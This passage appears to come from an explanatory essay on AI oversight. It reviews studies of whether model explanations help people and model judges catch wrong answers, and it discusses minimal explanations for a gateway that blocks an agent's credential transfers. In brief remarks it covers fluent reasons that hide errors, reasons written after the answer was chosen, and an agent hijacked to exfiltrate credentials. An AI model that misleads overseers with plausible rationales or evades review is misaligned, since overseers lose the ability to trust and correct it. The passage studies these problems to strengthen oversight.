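| Wrong | Correct | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 5 | 0 (0%) |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%, but the balanced score is (100 + 80 + 40 + 0) ÷ 4 = 55%. Someone who upholds every block scores 50%, because all the blocks in two of the four groups are wrong. An explanation that never changes anyone's mind also scores 50%, since people get the same two groups right and the other two wrong. Weighting the groups equally keeps the 80 easy cases from outweighing the ten that matter most to an overseer.

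Zhu and colleagues tested the model's reasons on 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test. They used a model's answers to 40 competition-level maths problems, ten from each group, although here another language model's judgments determined the groups. Each student judged eight answers with the reasons and eight without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the reasons and 80.9% with them. The difference was about four judgments out of 152, which is too small to show that the reasons did harm, but the result suggests that they gave little help to people who could already work through the problems.

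The reasons helped language models much more when the models had to judge answers without first working through the problem. In that case, the reasons raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%. When the models could reason first, they were right 85% of the time even without the reasons. An explanation may therefore help an overseer most when she lacks the time or skill to work out the verdict herself, but that is also when she is least able to recognize a bad explanation.

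Zhu and colleagues then used language models as judges to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. The judges also caught fewer of the model Tulu's mistakes in school arithmetic after a stage of training that taught it to write answers people prefer. Among mistakes that the judges missed without the reasons, the share they caught with the reasons fell from 72% to 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes every answer more fluent, removing clumsy wording that might have revealed an error.

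Part of the pattern may have a less worrying cause. A strong model's remaining mistakes are on hard questions, where anyone would struggle to spot errors, and four groups can only partly correct for that. The comparison also relies on language models' judgments, which agreed only moderately with the students'. Still, fluent reasons are a poor sign that an answer is right, especially since a model may have written them after choosing the answer.

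Rewriting the reasons in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help the judges, but two methods that added new information did. For maths, a model compared the answer with several alternative answers and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten reasons marked the claims that model had flagged. At the gateway, the equivalent would be a second detector that inspects the supposed credentials and reports "this key has the format of a test key". Shortening an explanation to a minimal set adds no such information.

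### A test across many kinds of task

Rishub Jain, who co-led the fact-checking study, also worked on a broader one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026). The team put together 1,886 questions on academic knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, and collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time.

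People could correct few of the model's errors, since they were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Dividing questions between people and the model by confidence reached 69.3% at best, a gain of 0.4 percentage points that the study was far too small to confirm. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Sending people only the low-confidence cases, as in the method that worked for fact-checking, would therefore miss many of the errors an overseer most needs to see.

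Xu and colleagues also tested showing people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points (about eight questions) on the 46 questions the model got right, and by 5.3 points (about four questions) on the 76 it got wrong. The second increase was not significant.

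Xu and colleagues interpret this pattern as overreliance. But the numbers show a smaller benefit on the model's errors, not the harm that Jain and colleagues found. Xu and colleagues' reading of individual answers is better evidence of overreliance, since people tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

In another form of help, the model split each question into parts and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. This helped with some factual questions but not at all with deception. When the task was to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced questions about gardening, so nobody had to consider whether the assistant was deceptive. An explanation of an agent's request could fail in the same way if it cites only facts about the payload's content when the danger is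 that someone has hijacked the agent.

### When a minimal set should help

None of these studies tested a formally minimal explanation, but together they suggest that one should help an overseer catch errors if it has few premises, she can check each premise quickly, and she can see how they lead to the verdict. A minimal set of 300 pixels meets none of these conditions, but {credentials, external destination} meets all three if the screen shows the relevant line of the payload, the owner of the server and the rule against sending credentials outside the company.

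Even under these conditions, the explanation will expose some errors and miss others:

| Why the block is wrong | What reveals the error | Does the minimal set help? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector mistook a dummy key for a real one | Opening the payload | Yes, by pointing to the key |
| The rule is too strict, because a contract allows this transfer | The rule, and knowledge of the contract | Only if the screen also shows the rule |
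| The gateway ignores a fact that should matter, such as a manager's approval | The missing fact | No, because the gateway never uses it |

The last row shows the limit of the guarantee. It covers only what the gateway did, but an overseer has to decide what the gateway should have done. A fact outside the gateway's vocabulary can settle that question, and an explanation that looks complete might discourage her from looking for such a fact.

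A company can test whether explanations help people catch wrong verdicts by comparing at least three displays: the verdict alone, the verdict with a minimal set, and the premises with their evidence but no verdict. It should test each kind of error in the table separately, because people's success at catching mislabelled keys could hide their failure to catch missing approvals. A different group should see each display, so that nobody judges the same request twice.

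A company needs about 390 judgments of wrong verdicts per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that people catch. It needs more if the same people make many of the judgments. If only one block in a hundred is wrong, collecting that many from ordinary traffic would take about 39,000 judgments per display, so the designer will have to add wrong blocks deliberately.

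That makes errors unusually common during the test. In the study by Warren and colleagues, half the verdicts were wrong, and in the maze studies usually one in five. People who often see errors probably look harder for them than an overseer who sees one a week. A company can check for this by occasionally adding a block it knows is wrong to an overseer's normal queue and recording whether she overturns it.
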